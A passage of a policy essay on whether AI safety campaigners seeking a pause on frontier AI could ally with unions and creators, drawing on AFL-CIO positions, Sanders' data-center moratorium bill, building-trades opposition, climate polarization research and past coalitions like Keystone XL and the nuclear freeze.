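Most of the job-protection demands concern what happens to people after a company has built a model, so they don't restrict frontier training. The main exception is the opt-in rule, whose effect depends on whether it covers existing models. If it does, it could force companies to retrain from scratch, as Ortiz's testimony implied, while a rule covering only future models would give them time to buy licences. Barnett's objection that the rule may block the wrong input applies to both versions.

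Income support could make a pause harder to win, depending on who pays for it. If the money came from a share of AI profits, recipients would have a reason to want the companies to grow. Royalties would have a similar effect on creators. Support funded by general taxation would tie people's incomes to the AI industry less directly, but it might still calm some of the anger that a campaign for a pause could draw on.

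A construction moratorium and a limit on training compute restrict different things, though they can look alike. A moratorium would block new data centers that serve ordinary customers as well as those that train new models, but it would let a company use its existing data centers for one very large training run. A training limit would forbid that run but allow construction to continue, which matters a great deal to an electricians' union.

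### When an ally would settle and leave

One commenter on Ellen's 2023 plan to fund creators' lawsuits pointed out that campaigns like this could succeed without reducing extinction risk. Creators might receive fair royalties, or people who lost work might get a basic income and a share of profits worth at least as much as their old pay. Most might be happy with that, and AI companies could keep building more powerful models. The commenter thought only an indefinite global pause on frontier development would solve both problems.

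Ellen called a basic income for creatives "absolutely unrealistic", given how AI companies compete for profit, lobby and avoid taxes. He added that, besides money, creatives wanted companies to ask for consent before training on their work, and that the ones he talked to wanted no large generative models that regurgitated that work. He thought this matched what AI safety people wanted in practice. The commenter replied that a government would probably impose the basic income, under pressure from people who had lost their jobs. Ellen doubted this too, because those people would also be entangled with the companies' products and would struggle to unite behind one demand.

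Ellen was right that consent matters, but people who can refuse can also agree for a price, as the Authors Guild implied by asking for both permission and payment. One author's refusal could not stop a training run, because the company could train on other people's work. Requiring consent would seriously obstruct frontier training only if very many owners refused to sell at any price the companies could afford.

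An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a coalition. Suppose a creators' group and a safety group campaign together for a pause and for control over creative work, and have a 30% chance of winning. If the creators leave, the safety group on its own has a 5% chance of winning a pause. Victory would be worth 100 units to the creators, and they give up 10 by staying in the campaign. The AI companies would lose 500 from a pause.

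Staying is worth 20 units to the creators (30% of 100, minus 10). The companies expect to lose 150 units if the coalition holds (30% of 500) and 25 if it breaks up (5% of 500), so the creators' departure is worth 125 to them. The companies can break up the coalition with any offer worth more than 20 to the creators that costs the companies less than 125.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Value to creators of staying | Value to creators of the offer | Cost to companies | Result |
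|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies offer royalties, and creators mainly want money | 20 | 40 | 40 | Creators leave |
| Companies offer the same royalties, but creators mainly want control | 20 | 15 | 40 | Creators stay |
| Companies add an opt-in rule to the royalties | 20 | 60 | 80 | Creators leave |
| Creators expect AI to replace them, so victory is worth 500 to them | 140 | At most 125 | At most 125 | Creators stay |

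Ellen's reply describes the second situation well, but companies that learn what the creators want can improve the offer, as in the third. A stronger coalition might not solve the problem either. With a 60% chance of winning, staying would be worth 50 units to the creators, but their departure would be worth 275 to the companies, which could afford to offer more. The coalition is safe from a buy-off only if the creators have a large stake of their own in the pause. With the original 30% chance, they would need to value victory at more than 450 units.

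When the creators leave, the safety group has the same 5% chance of a pause that it would have had without them, but it has spent effort on the alliance. A possible buy-off is therefore a fairly weak reason not to try an alliance. It would be a stronger reason if the settlement made the companies look responsible and lowered the chance of a pause below 5%.

The example also depends on one group being able to settle on behalf of all creators. Authors, illustrators and actors had separate representatives in 2023, so AI companies would have needed several settlements. The strikes fit the example even less well, because the studios settled to resume production and had no obvious reason to pay to break up a campaign against OpenAI.

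Artists also had reason to fear that the safety groups would settle without them. A government could have granted the March 2023 letter's request in full and left GPT-4 and the image generators on sale, and the safety groups might then have stopped campaigning for artists.

### Whether a ban on superintelligence would protect jobs

The best argument that the two groups want the same thing is that superintelligence, by definition, could do the work of nearly every writer, programmer or accountant if it were cheap enough. A union's bargaining power depends on employers needing its members. If employers no longer needed them, contracts limiting AI use would be hard to renew. A ban on superintelligence would prevent this as well as the loss of control that the safety movement fears. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 relies on a similar connection between replacing workers and concentrating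 power.

This gives unions a reason to support a ban even if they think extinction is far-fetched. It also resembles the one case in the example where creators refuse every offer the companies can afford. The reason is weaker for people who expect AI to change their work without replacing them, or who doubt that superintelligence is possible. Ortiz, who had a low opinion of what generative models can create, might not have thought a ban was urgent.

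A ban on superintelligence would also not protect jobs that less capable systems could take. The 2023 writers' strike concerned models that studios could already use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler cited a Goldman Sachs estimate in an April 2026 speech that about 7% of American workers could be displaced over the next ten years. Losses on that scale would not require superintelligence, so a union would still need its other demands after winning a ban.

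The argument is much weaker in the other direction, from job protection to safety. Most job-protection rules apply when an employer uses AI on its staff or sells a service to the public, but not necessarily when an AI company uses an unreleased model to help design the next one. A rule requiring a human to decide on dismissals would protect the company's researchers from automated firing, but the model could still write code and run experiments. A strict limit on replacing staff would keep those researchers employed while the model did more of the work.

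The same is true of rules for a particular occupation. The Teamsters, who represent drivers, want to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the road unless they have a human "safety operator" (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). If it worked, that would save many jobs, but it would not affect a laboratory training a more capable general model, except perhaps by reducing some companies' future income.

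Testing rules could serve both unions and safety groups if lawmakers wrote them broadly enough. A requirement to test AI "before use" might cover only customers' use, or it might also cover a company's own research. Safety groups in a coalition with unions would have had good reason to insist on the broader wording, because a law without it could meet every job-protection demand and still not cover the most dangerous work. The unions would have given up little by agreeing to it.

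### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO, whose 65 unions have nearly 15 million members, launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025 and called it the labor movement's first comprehensive agenda on the subject. The accompanying document, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has eight principles, most of them about the workplace. Under these principles, employers would negotiate over new technology and give advance notice if it would eliminate jobs. Workers who lost their jobs would receive income support and retraining. A human would review automated decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and workers could appeal them.

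The federation also opposes training AI on creative works without "explicit consent and compensation". It wants AI to augment workers rather than push millions out of their jobs.

None of the principles concerns extinction, superintelligence or limits on developers' compute, but some would be useful to the safety movement. The federation wants companies to test AI systems before and during use, legal protection for workers who report dangers, and financial penalties when systems harm the public. It also wants workers to take part in publicly funded AI research. A safety group could probably have supported all of this without changing its own demands, though the programme it endorsed would not have included them.

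The AFL-CIO adopted a stronger text, the resolution *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), at its convention in June 2026. The federation promised to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from recklessly releasing untested and potentially dangerous technologies, and it wanted working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. The word "whether" would allow for a ban, but the specific demands that follow concern workplace rules, a stronger safety net, bargaining rights and training.

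Shuler has consistently described this as a dispute over who benefits from AI. "This is not about workers being anti-technology," she said at the National Press Club in April 2026. "What we are is anti-greed." The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* also quotes her calling unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime".

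Shuler cited the federation's survey of more than 1,200 workers. Broadband Breakfast reports that 95% of them wanted a human to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and that 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. The federation ran the survey itself, and the figures she gave concern treatment at work rather than the speed of AI development.

Shuler was less enthusiastic about sharing AI companies' profits. In June, Semafor reporter Mueller asked her about a proposal for AI companies to give the federal government equity and for the public to receive the returns. Shuler doubted that the Trump administration would use such a scheme to benefit workers, and said the idea had not been the federation's vision of how the economy could work better. Her response is some evidence against the assumption that labor would settle for money, but it isn't strong, because she distrusted the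 people offering the deal and her federation's resolution demands a share of AI's economic gains.

These documents are from two to three years after the period discussed here, but they are probably a fair guide to what the federation would have put into a joint platform in 2023. The federation signed the October 2023 letter that complained about the Bletchley summit's focus on "remote" risks, and its agenda still contains no demand aimed at loss of control. The agenda did not require anyone to weaken a demand for a pause, but the federation had many priorities of its own to promote.

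In early 2025, Leicht predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that labor issues would "swallow any issue they become a part of", because voters notice job losses and politicians have plenty of experience in promising to prevent them. If so, a safety demand might get little attention even without a formal alliance. But Leicht also thought that politically risky measures, such as slowing AI development, were unlikely to pass without broad political support, so a safety movement that avoided labor politics might keep its message intact but lack the votes for a pause.

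### Sanders' moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders put demands from both groups into one bill. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on March 25, 2026, and described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity" (Sanders Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

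The bill, Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have equipment for very dense or liquid-cooled computing. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to:

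- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity"
- prevent job losses due to AI and share the wealth that AI companies generate with the public
- let affected communities reject a data center, and stop new ones from raising consumers' bills, harming the environment or taking government subsidies
- ensure that new data centers create union jobs with strong standards, including prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships.

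The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. This partly answers the objection that construction would move abroad.

The opening findings quote the 2023 pause letter at length, including its GPT-4 threshold and six-month minimum, and a later call for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the provisions that would have legal force contain neither a training threshold nor a ban, so companies could keep training larger models in existing data centers. Once the moratorium ended, the main safeguard against catastrophe would be a review before release, which might not apply to a model that a company kept for its own research.

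By the textual test for dilution, this is a clear loss of specific terms. The bill is stronger than the 2023 letter in other respects, since it would be binding and its moratorium would have no fixed end. But it is a bill written by legislators rather than a platform signed by unions and safety groups, so it doesn't prove that an alliance would have made the same changes.

The conditions offer some protection against a buy-off, because under the bill's terms Congress would have to meet all of them to end the moratorium. It could not grant union jobs and ignore the safety review. A later Congress could still repeal the law with an ordinary vote. The long list of conditions also gives more people a reason to oppose the bill. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

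On April 16, 2026, Sanders held a press conference with several of the country's most prominent union leaders, including Shuler, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, and Randi Weingarten and Becky Pringle, who head the two national teachers' unions. Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Fain said that workers had to get their fair share and that he had been pressing for a 32-hour week. A shorter week would let workers benefit from AI without slowing it down.

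Labor support for the moratorium was not as broad as it looked at the event. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported that only two of the union leaders there, the heads of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants, explicitly supported a slowdown. The nurses' union formally endorsed the bill, but the flight attendants' union had not by June.

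Weingarten later said her American Federation of Teachers did not support a moratorium and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO". One of its affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, had endorsed the bill. When Mueller asked Shuler in June whether this meant she would not support a data-center moratorium, she answered "No."

The nurses' reasons also differed from the safety movement's. Jamie Brown, a co-president of their union, objected that hospital executives were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and override nurses' judgment. She called the expansion of data centers a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. The nurses' example shows that a union can endorse a strong measure to slow AI without adopting the argument about extinction.

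### The unions that build the data centers

Construction unions, known as the building trades, are the labor movement's most determined opponents of a moratorium. Their umbrella body, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), represents more than 3 million people in the United States and Canada. It has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers, according to Bloomberg Law.

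Data centers have become a large part of some union members' work. A union official in central Ohio estimated that they provided at least 40% of his building-trades council's working hours, and a spokesperson for an electricians' local around Washington, D.C., put its share at 50% or more. The Associated Press' *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) also reports that a Pennsylvania boilermakers' local had gone four years without recruiting an apprentice and was now assembling a class of more than 200, as demand for new power plants grew. Union labor's share of data-center work nationally is less certain. The plumbers' union says its members work on over 90% of American data-center projects, but a contractors' association thinks only about a third of data-center construction workers are probably unionized. Both could be true, since a project can employ a few union plumbers among many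 other workers.

To protect the work, these unions lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which was later vetoed, and against proposed standards in Illinois that included requiring data centers to supply their own energy. In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers told its members to urge Congress to reject any ban on data-center construction and support labor standards instead. Sanders's bill included those standards, but the electricians wanted them without the moratorium. Bomey reported that by October, unions including the electricians and plumbers had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums.

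Some unions have made support for data centers a condition of their political support. Townhall's *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America’s Future* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative outlet that draws on The Wall Street Journal, says that a Washington-area steamfitters' local warned candidates not to expect its endorsement if they opposed new data centers. It also reports that a Kansas union endorsed a Republican for governor, mainly because the Democrat opposed data-center development.

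Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' union, argued that his members would gain nothing by refusing data center work, because "the data centers would still be getting built". Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that public opposition to AI has put construction unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies about safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. The companies do seem to value the unions' support. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that it was "helpful to have us in the room" when a project needed local approval. But the unions' influence comes partly from helping to get projects approved, so supporting a limit on the industry's growth would put that influence at risk.

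Union bodies with fewer construction workers have sometimes opposed new data centers. In July 2026 the Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, a regional body of the AFL-CIO in Michigan, called for a moratorium on large ones. Its president, Ian Robinson, said most of its members worked outside construction and paid the costs without benefiting from the building work, according to WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026). Delegates to AFSCME, the public employees' union, proposed in a resolution that the union consider supporting state and local moratoriums (AFSCME's *Data Centers*). In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Stephen Lerner urges the whole labor movement to oppose data centers.

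### What a divided labor movement does to a joint demand

A federation with members on both sides tends to adopt policies that neither side will block. The AFL-CIO did this in its June resolution on data centers, which calls for companies to build and run them with union labor, conserve energy and water, pay a fair share of the costs of both, and disclose more about their operations. The building trades can accept these terms because none stops construction. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, said the resolution fell short and the unions needed to meet to discuss how AI affected each of their sectors.

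If safety groups had wanted the AFL-CIO as an ally, they would probably have had to leave any limit on construction out of the joint text. They could have kept the limit by working with individual unions such as the nurses, but would have had fewer members behind them. The teachers' union's position suggests that they could have lost support beyond the building trades, since some unions with no construction jobs at stake defer to the federation. The federation had managed earlier disputes between unions over climate policy, but Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that this dispute was more direct because "the actual technology is the threat".

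Opponents of a strong bill can also use the division. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that she had struggled to get her colleagues' support for a bill to regulate data centers because it competed with a union-backed bill she considered weaker. A legislator who prefers the weaker bill can truthfully claim to be siding with labor, even if every union in the safety groups' coalition supports the stronger one.

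The division matters less for demands that do not restrict construction. Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, opposed a moratorium partly because she expected data centers to serve hospitals and universities, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). A ban on superintelligence or a limit on the largest training runs would still allow data centers for those uses. But either measure might reduce the number of very large data centers that AI companies order, and the building trades could then oppose it too. A safety group could offer them guarantees about other infrastructure work, but the AI companies are already offering contracts.

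In 2023 the building trades would probably have had less reason to resist a halt to data center construction, because much of the current boom came later. Writers and actors do not build data centers, so a coalition with their unions alone could have supported a halt without an internal dispute over jobs. It would have been much smaller than one that included the AFL-CIO.

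## What earlier movements show about alliances and party labels

A coalition with writers and actors would have avoided a fight over construction jobs, but it might have led people to associate the demand for a pause with one party or political camp, a process called partisan coding. American unions mostly endorse Democrats, and so do many famous actors. If Republicans had come to think of a pause as a Democratic idea, the safety movement could have lost votes it needed in Congress even without changing its demand.

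### A warning from climate politics

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, compares AI safety campaigners to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, which would make people wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. The essay makes the same criticism of safety campaigners who comment on immigration, the Middle East or housing in San Francisco, and calls this "hobby politics". Campaigning for compute limits, licensing and treaties is different, because the movement can't reach its goals without it.

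The author's main evidence comes from climate politics. Campaigners had a message that should have appealed to everyone, but American opinion still split by party. The essay puts much of the blame on the industries that carbon taxes and drilling limits would have hurt, which spent decades portraying climate policy as a left-wing cause. It also blames activists for taking positions on so many other issues that skeptical Republicans saw climate as part of a package they disliked.

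These explanations have different implications for an alliance. If industry was responsible, AI companies could have tried to attach a party label to the safety movement whoever its allies were. If the activists' other causes were responsible, a coalition with unions would have been an avoidable risk. According to the essay, climate policies also resembled what the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. A pause in AI development would have resembled it too, with or without allies.

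### Why American opinion on climate split by party

Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change until about 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

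Industry tried to turn people against climate policy. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) traces an organised campaign against climate science to the early 1990s. Conservative foundations and think tanks led it, partly with money from oil and coal companies. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders began to attack mainstream climate research and promote the few scientists who rejected it. McCright and Dunlap also argue that journalists' habit of presenting both sides gave these scientists far more attention than their work deserved.

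Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on a backlash against Democrats in explaining Republicans' climate skepticism. They compared nearly 200 opinion polls with news coverage and found that this skepticism was associated with messages from Democratic politicians. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more skeptical views.

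In their Breakthrough Institute article, the two researchers doubt that much of the industry's campaign reached the public through the news. People and groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25% of articles about it between 1984 and 2014. But 25% could be enough to affect opinion. The researchers also found that close to 45% of coverage emphasised scientific uncertainty during the Kyoto debate, when the parties were beginning to diverge. By 2014 that share had fallen to about 10%, yet the partisan gap kept growing. The industry's campaign therefore probably explains how the split began better than it explains why the split became so wide.

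Al Gore was the most prominent Democratic messenger. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of Fox News stories about it. Republican politicians appeared much less often, and under 20% of their messages during George W. Bush's presidency cast doubt on the science. Many Republican voters heard about climate change mainly from politicians they already opposed.

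The polls can't prove that Democrats caused the backlash, since Democrats may have spoken up most when Congress was considering laws that Republicans disliked anyway. The experiment is better evidence of cause, although it measured the immediate reactions of people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, also concluded that conservatives doubted global warming in large part because of what political elites said. How much news conservatives took in strongly predicted their doubts about climate change but had no effect on their views of evolution.

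This research examines who spoke about climate change, so it doesn't directly test whether activists lost support by talking about other things. But Gore met the essay's standard of discipline by talking about climate change. His problem was that he had been a Democratic vice president and presidential candidate. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, found similar partisan patterns for other environmental problems in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, which also suggests the split did not depend much on the behavior of climate activists.

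The essay's advice to recruit champions in both parties therefore has more support than its complaint about undisciplined activists. The evidence still counts against an alliance with actors and writers, because famous actors attract coverage and Republican voters might have reacted to them much as they reacted to Gore.

### Whether job loss counts as a second cause

The essay does not list job loss among its examples of hobby politics. It treats preventing humanity from becoming "fully disempowered" as a central aim, and people whose labor nobody needed would have lost a great deal of power. But it also tells campaigners to express only the opinions their central aims require. By that rule, a limit on scanning background actors would be a separate cause, as would most of the job-protection demands of 2023.

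The rule seems too strict for job loss. The astronomer damages her credibility because zoning has nothing to do with asteroids. Someone who says AI could replace screenwriters and might later escape human control is making both claims about the same technology. Listeners may find one claim unconvincing, but they have little reason to doubt that the speaker believes both.

The essay's readers argued about whether the movement should ally with the left. One thought the safety community's aversion to the left had helped AI companies, because people without the left's suspicion of commercial motives had gone to work for them. The author replied that much of the left considered AI a scam, and so disagreed with the safety movement's basic premise. This was an obstacle to allying with artists such as Ortiz, who thought little of what the models could create. It is less of an obstacle with workers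 who expect to lose their jobs to AI, since they must think it works at least fairly well.

Two experiments on climate policy suggest that jobs are a safer addition to a climate package than many other causes. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, asked 2,476 Americans to choose between pairs of climate packages whose contents varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each item changed the chance that people would choose a package. Compared with no economic policy, a job guarantee raised that chance by 12 percentage points, unionized clean-energy jobs by 10, and retraining for fossil-fuel workers by 6. The researchers found no strong evidence that these items reduced Republican support. Government health insurance and free college also made packages more popular overall,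 but less popular with Republicans.

Cost had a larger effect than any of these additions. Support was 21 points lower when a package raised a household's monthly energy bill by $55 instead of $10. A popular ally may therefore not be able to make up for the support that an expensive demand loses.

*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a simpler experiment. The researchers showed some of their 2,521 participants four climate policies alone, and others the same policies paired with another measure. None of the pairings increased support. Economic redistribution, a category that included unionized clean-energy jobs, made no significant difference. Social-justice measures, such as awarding at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts to businesses owned by women or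 racial minorities, reduced support among conservatives without significantly increasing it among liberals.

The results of the two experiments may differ because the researchers asked different questions. People who have to choose between two packages can prefer the one with a job guarantee without supporting either. Marshall and colleagues asked how strongly people supported each policy, which is closer to what a legislator wants to know. But they combined union jobs with cash payments, a tax increase on high earners and public health insurance, so their result provides little evidence about union jobs alone. Based on both experiments, I think the content of job protection would not have driven many Republicans away, and might not have attracted many either.

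Adding a conservative policy to balance a coalition could also have failed. When Marshall and colleagues paired the climate policies with a pause on new environmental regulations, support fell among liberals and did not rise significantly among conservatives.

However, voters rarely judge a package by its content alone. The Green New Deal, which progressive Democrats were promoting in late 2018, combined climate policy with jobs, much as a joint AI platform would combine safety with jobs. According to The Hill's *Poll*, 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it in a December 2018 survey that did not name the politicians behind it. Most respondents had never heard of it. Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?* reports that support among Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week then fell from 54% to 22% in about four months.

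Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* notes that support fell much less among Republicans who did not regularly watch Fox News. Regular viewers may have differed from other Republicans in other ways, so this does not prove that Fox caused the whole decline. But it suggests that a joint platform can quickly lose one party's voters once they learn whose platform it is, even if they liked its contents.

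### What held unions and environmentalists together

American unions and environmentalists have worked together most easily when the same hazard threatened workers and the public. In 1973, for example, environmental groups supported a strike by Shell oil workers who wanted more say over health and safety. Later alliances relied more on the promise of new jobs. In 2006 the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, founded the BlueGreen Alliance to promote jobs in clean energy.

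Alliances were harder to hold together when a climate policy threatened existing jobs. In 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. More than one in six House Democrats voted against it, and part of the resistance came from Democrats aligned with labor. The bill died in the Senate the next year.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 succeeded by subsidizing clean energy instead of capping emissions. Developers of most large projects could claim the full tax credits only if they paid prevailing wages and employed apprentices. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, won concessions that environmental-justice groups opposed, but the coalition held together. The law was weaker than a cap because it set no limit on the country's emissions, yet it was the most important climate law Congress had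 ever passed. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 Republicans phased out many of its credits early.

An AI coalition would have had trouble copying this bargain. Replacing coal plants with wind farms creates construction jobs. A pause in AI training creates no comparable industry, so safety groups would have had few new jobs to offer. They could only have helped unions protect existing ones.

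### The Keystone XL pipeline

The Keystone XL pipeline put one partner's demand in direct conflict with another's work. In 2008 the Canadian company TransCanada applied to build it to carry crude oil from Alberta's tar sands into the United States. The pipeline needed a presidential permit because it would cross the border, and environmental campaigners wanted the president to refuse.

The unions split largely by whether their members would do the work, as they later did over data centers. The Laborers, the Teamsters, the plumbers and the operating engineers had an agreement with TransCanada to build the pipeline with union labor. Two transit unions, whose members would not have built it, came out against it in August 2011. The State Department later estimated that construction would support about 42,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and other businesses, but that only about 50 would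 remain once the pipeline was running. Opponents emphasised the 50 permanent jobs, but this argument was less persuasive to construction workers, who expect to move from one temporary job to the next.

When President Obama rejected the Keystone XL pipeline permit in January 2012, the Laborers' union left the BlueGreen Alliance within days. The alliance had taken no position on the pipeline, but some of its members had sided with the environmental groups. The AFL-CIO, which had unions on both sides, endorsed building more pipelines in 2013 without mentioning Keystone.

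The environmentalists did not weaken their demand. Obama rejected the pipeline again in 2015, President Trump revived it in 2017, and the company abandoned it in 2021 after President Biden revoked its permit. Campaigners could hold out for a complete refusal because they needed to persuade only the president and had no joint text to negotiate. They worked with the unions that already agreed with them, and with Nebraska ranchers and Native American nations who wanted to protect their land and water.

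A pause in AI development would have been harder to defend in this way. A president acting alone can refuse a permit, but a lasting limit on training would have needed a law, and probably agreements with other countries. Safety campaigners could have kept their demand intact by choosing only partners who accepted it, but they would still have needed a majority in Congress.

### How Congress weakened the nuclear freeze

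The nuclear freeze campaign is a clearer example of dilution. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like the 2023 pause letter, it called for a halt that people could understand without technical knowledge. Churches, doctors, town meetings and some unions supported it, and a rally in New York in June 1982 drew up to a million people.

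The nuclear freeze proposal became weaker when it reached Congress. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution that left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to achieve a freeze. That August, supporters of a freeze lost in the House by two votes. The House passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but members had added a provision that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month, some members who had voted for the freeze helped the House approve money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate never passed the resolution.

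Legislators weakened the freeze campaign's demand while seeking a majority, although its partners had not diluted it by adding other demands. Even a strict single-issue coalition can therefore end up with a vague result. The softer wording only partly explains the change in the House vote, because Democrats had also gained seats in November 1982. Supporters can also point to the arms-control treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, but it is hard to know how much the movement contributed.

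### The anti-technology label

Critics have accused both safety advocates and artists of opposing technology. Some of the accusations against artists came from the safety community, including Barnett's talk of "neo-luddites."

Under the second Trump administration, the president's AI adviser David Sacks repeatedly attacked safety advocates. Leicht noted that this seemed odd, because they were perhaps the most pro-technology of the people Sacks disagreed with, while populists who worried about jobs were "more obviously luddite". Leicht argued that Sacks could attack the safety movement safely because it had no senators of its own in the Republican Party. If he had dismissed fears about jobs in the same way, powerful Republicans would have turned on him.

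If this is right, an alliance with people worried about jobs might have protected the safety movement from attack, even though it would have made the anti-technology label more accurate. Leicht does not draw that conclusion. He thinks populists understand AI poorly and may not keep supporting safety measures. He would prefer safety advocates to make a deal with the "tech right", the technology investors and executives allied with Trump.

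The nuclear freeze campaign offers some evidence of how much a hostile label hurts a movement. In October 1982, President Reagan suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement. The next month, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. The accusation may have reduced support for the freeze, but most of the measures still passed.

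The Green New Deal fared worse than the freeze. Opponents claimed it would ban hamburgers, although the resolution in Congress did not. Nobody can separate the effect of that claim from the effect of everything else Fox viewers heard. The freeze had sponsors in both parties, while the Green New Deal had only Democrats, which may help explain why hostile messages did more damage to the Green New Deal.

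A narrow movement can get a bad reputation too. After an attack motivated by writing about AI doom, Transformer suggested that such violence may have been foreseeable because the safety community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could direct people's anger into politics.

### The 2024 dispute over the term "AI safety"

By March 2024, people working on AI were worried that "safety" would lose its meaning and acquire a party label. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that the term had come to cover algorithmic bias and the diversity of AI-generated images as well as human extinction. The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

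Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. He guessed that people who worked on bias were broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts", but the article gives no evidence of such a plan. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, asked only that people be precise about which danger they meant.

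Others worried more that AI safety would become associated with one political party. Someone who had attended a federal advisory committee's discussion of the term "AI safety" told Albergotti that it now covered both political subjects, such as content moderation, and non-political ones, such as bioweapons. The danger was that conservatives would come to see all of it as "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that incidents like this would hurt the wider safety movement.

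Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that "AI safety" had always been a broad term and that Britain's safety institute had tried to narrow it. Her examples of the American approach included fraud against older people and algorithmic surveillance of workers. She said these issues had some support in both parties.

Nelson considered the treatment of workers a potentially unifying issue. The critics Albergotti quoted worried that bias, diversity and content moderation would make safety partisan, but they did not say this about jobs. This fits what Marshall and colleagues found about climate policy, where social-justice measures reduced conservative support and economic measures made little difference.

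The word "safety" became a liability. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed it from the names of their institutes, and Britain said that its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But both institutes continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, which was the work that mattered most to the safety movement.

### AI before it had a party label

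Neither American party had a settled position on AI in 2023. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, were promoting a licensing system together. In a reply to a reader, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* listed Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans with serious worries about AI, and noted that Trump had called it "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. By the 2010s, climate campaigners had few such potential allies left in the Republican Party.

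The lack of a party label made the choice of allies more important. People who know little about an issue tend to rely on politicians they trust, so the first prominent supporters of a pause could have shaped opinion for years. Republican opinion of the Green New Deal changed rapidly, which suggests the movement might have had little time to correct a bad first impression.

Republican voters also had less reason to defend AI companies than to defend oil and coal. The fossil fuel industry employs many people in Republican areas. Relatively few Republican voters depended on AI for work in 2023, although data-center construction has since changed this in some places. Leicht points out that the tech right brings few voters to the Republican coalition, while populists concerned about jobs bring voters in states the party needs. Job protection therefore had supporters on the right, even if the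 unions demanding it were close to Democrats.

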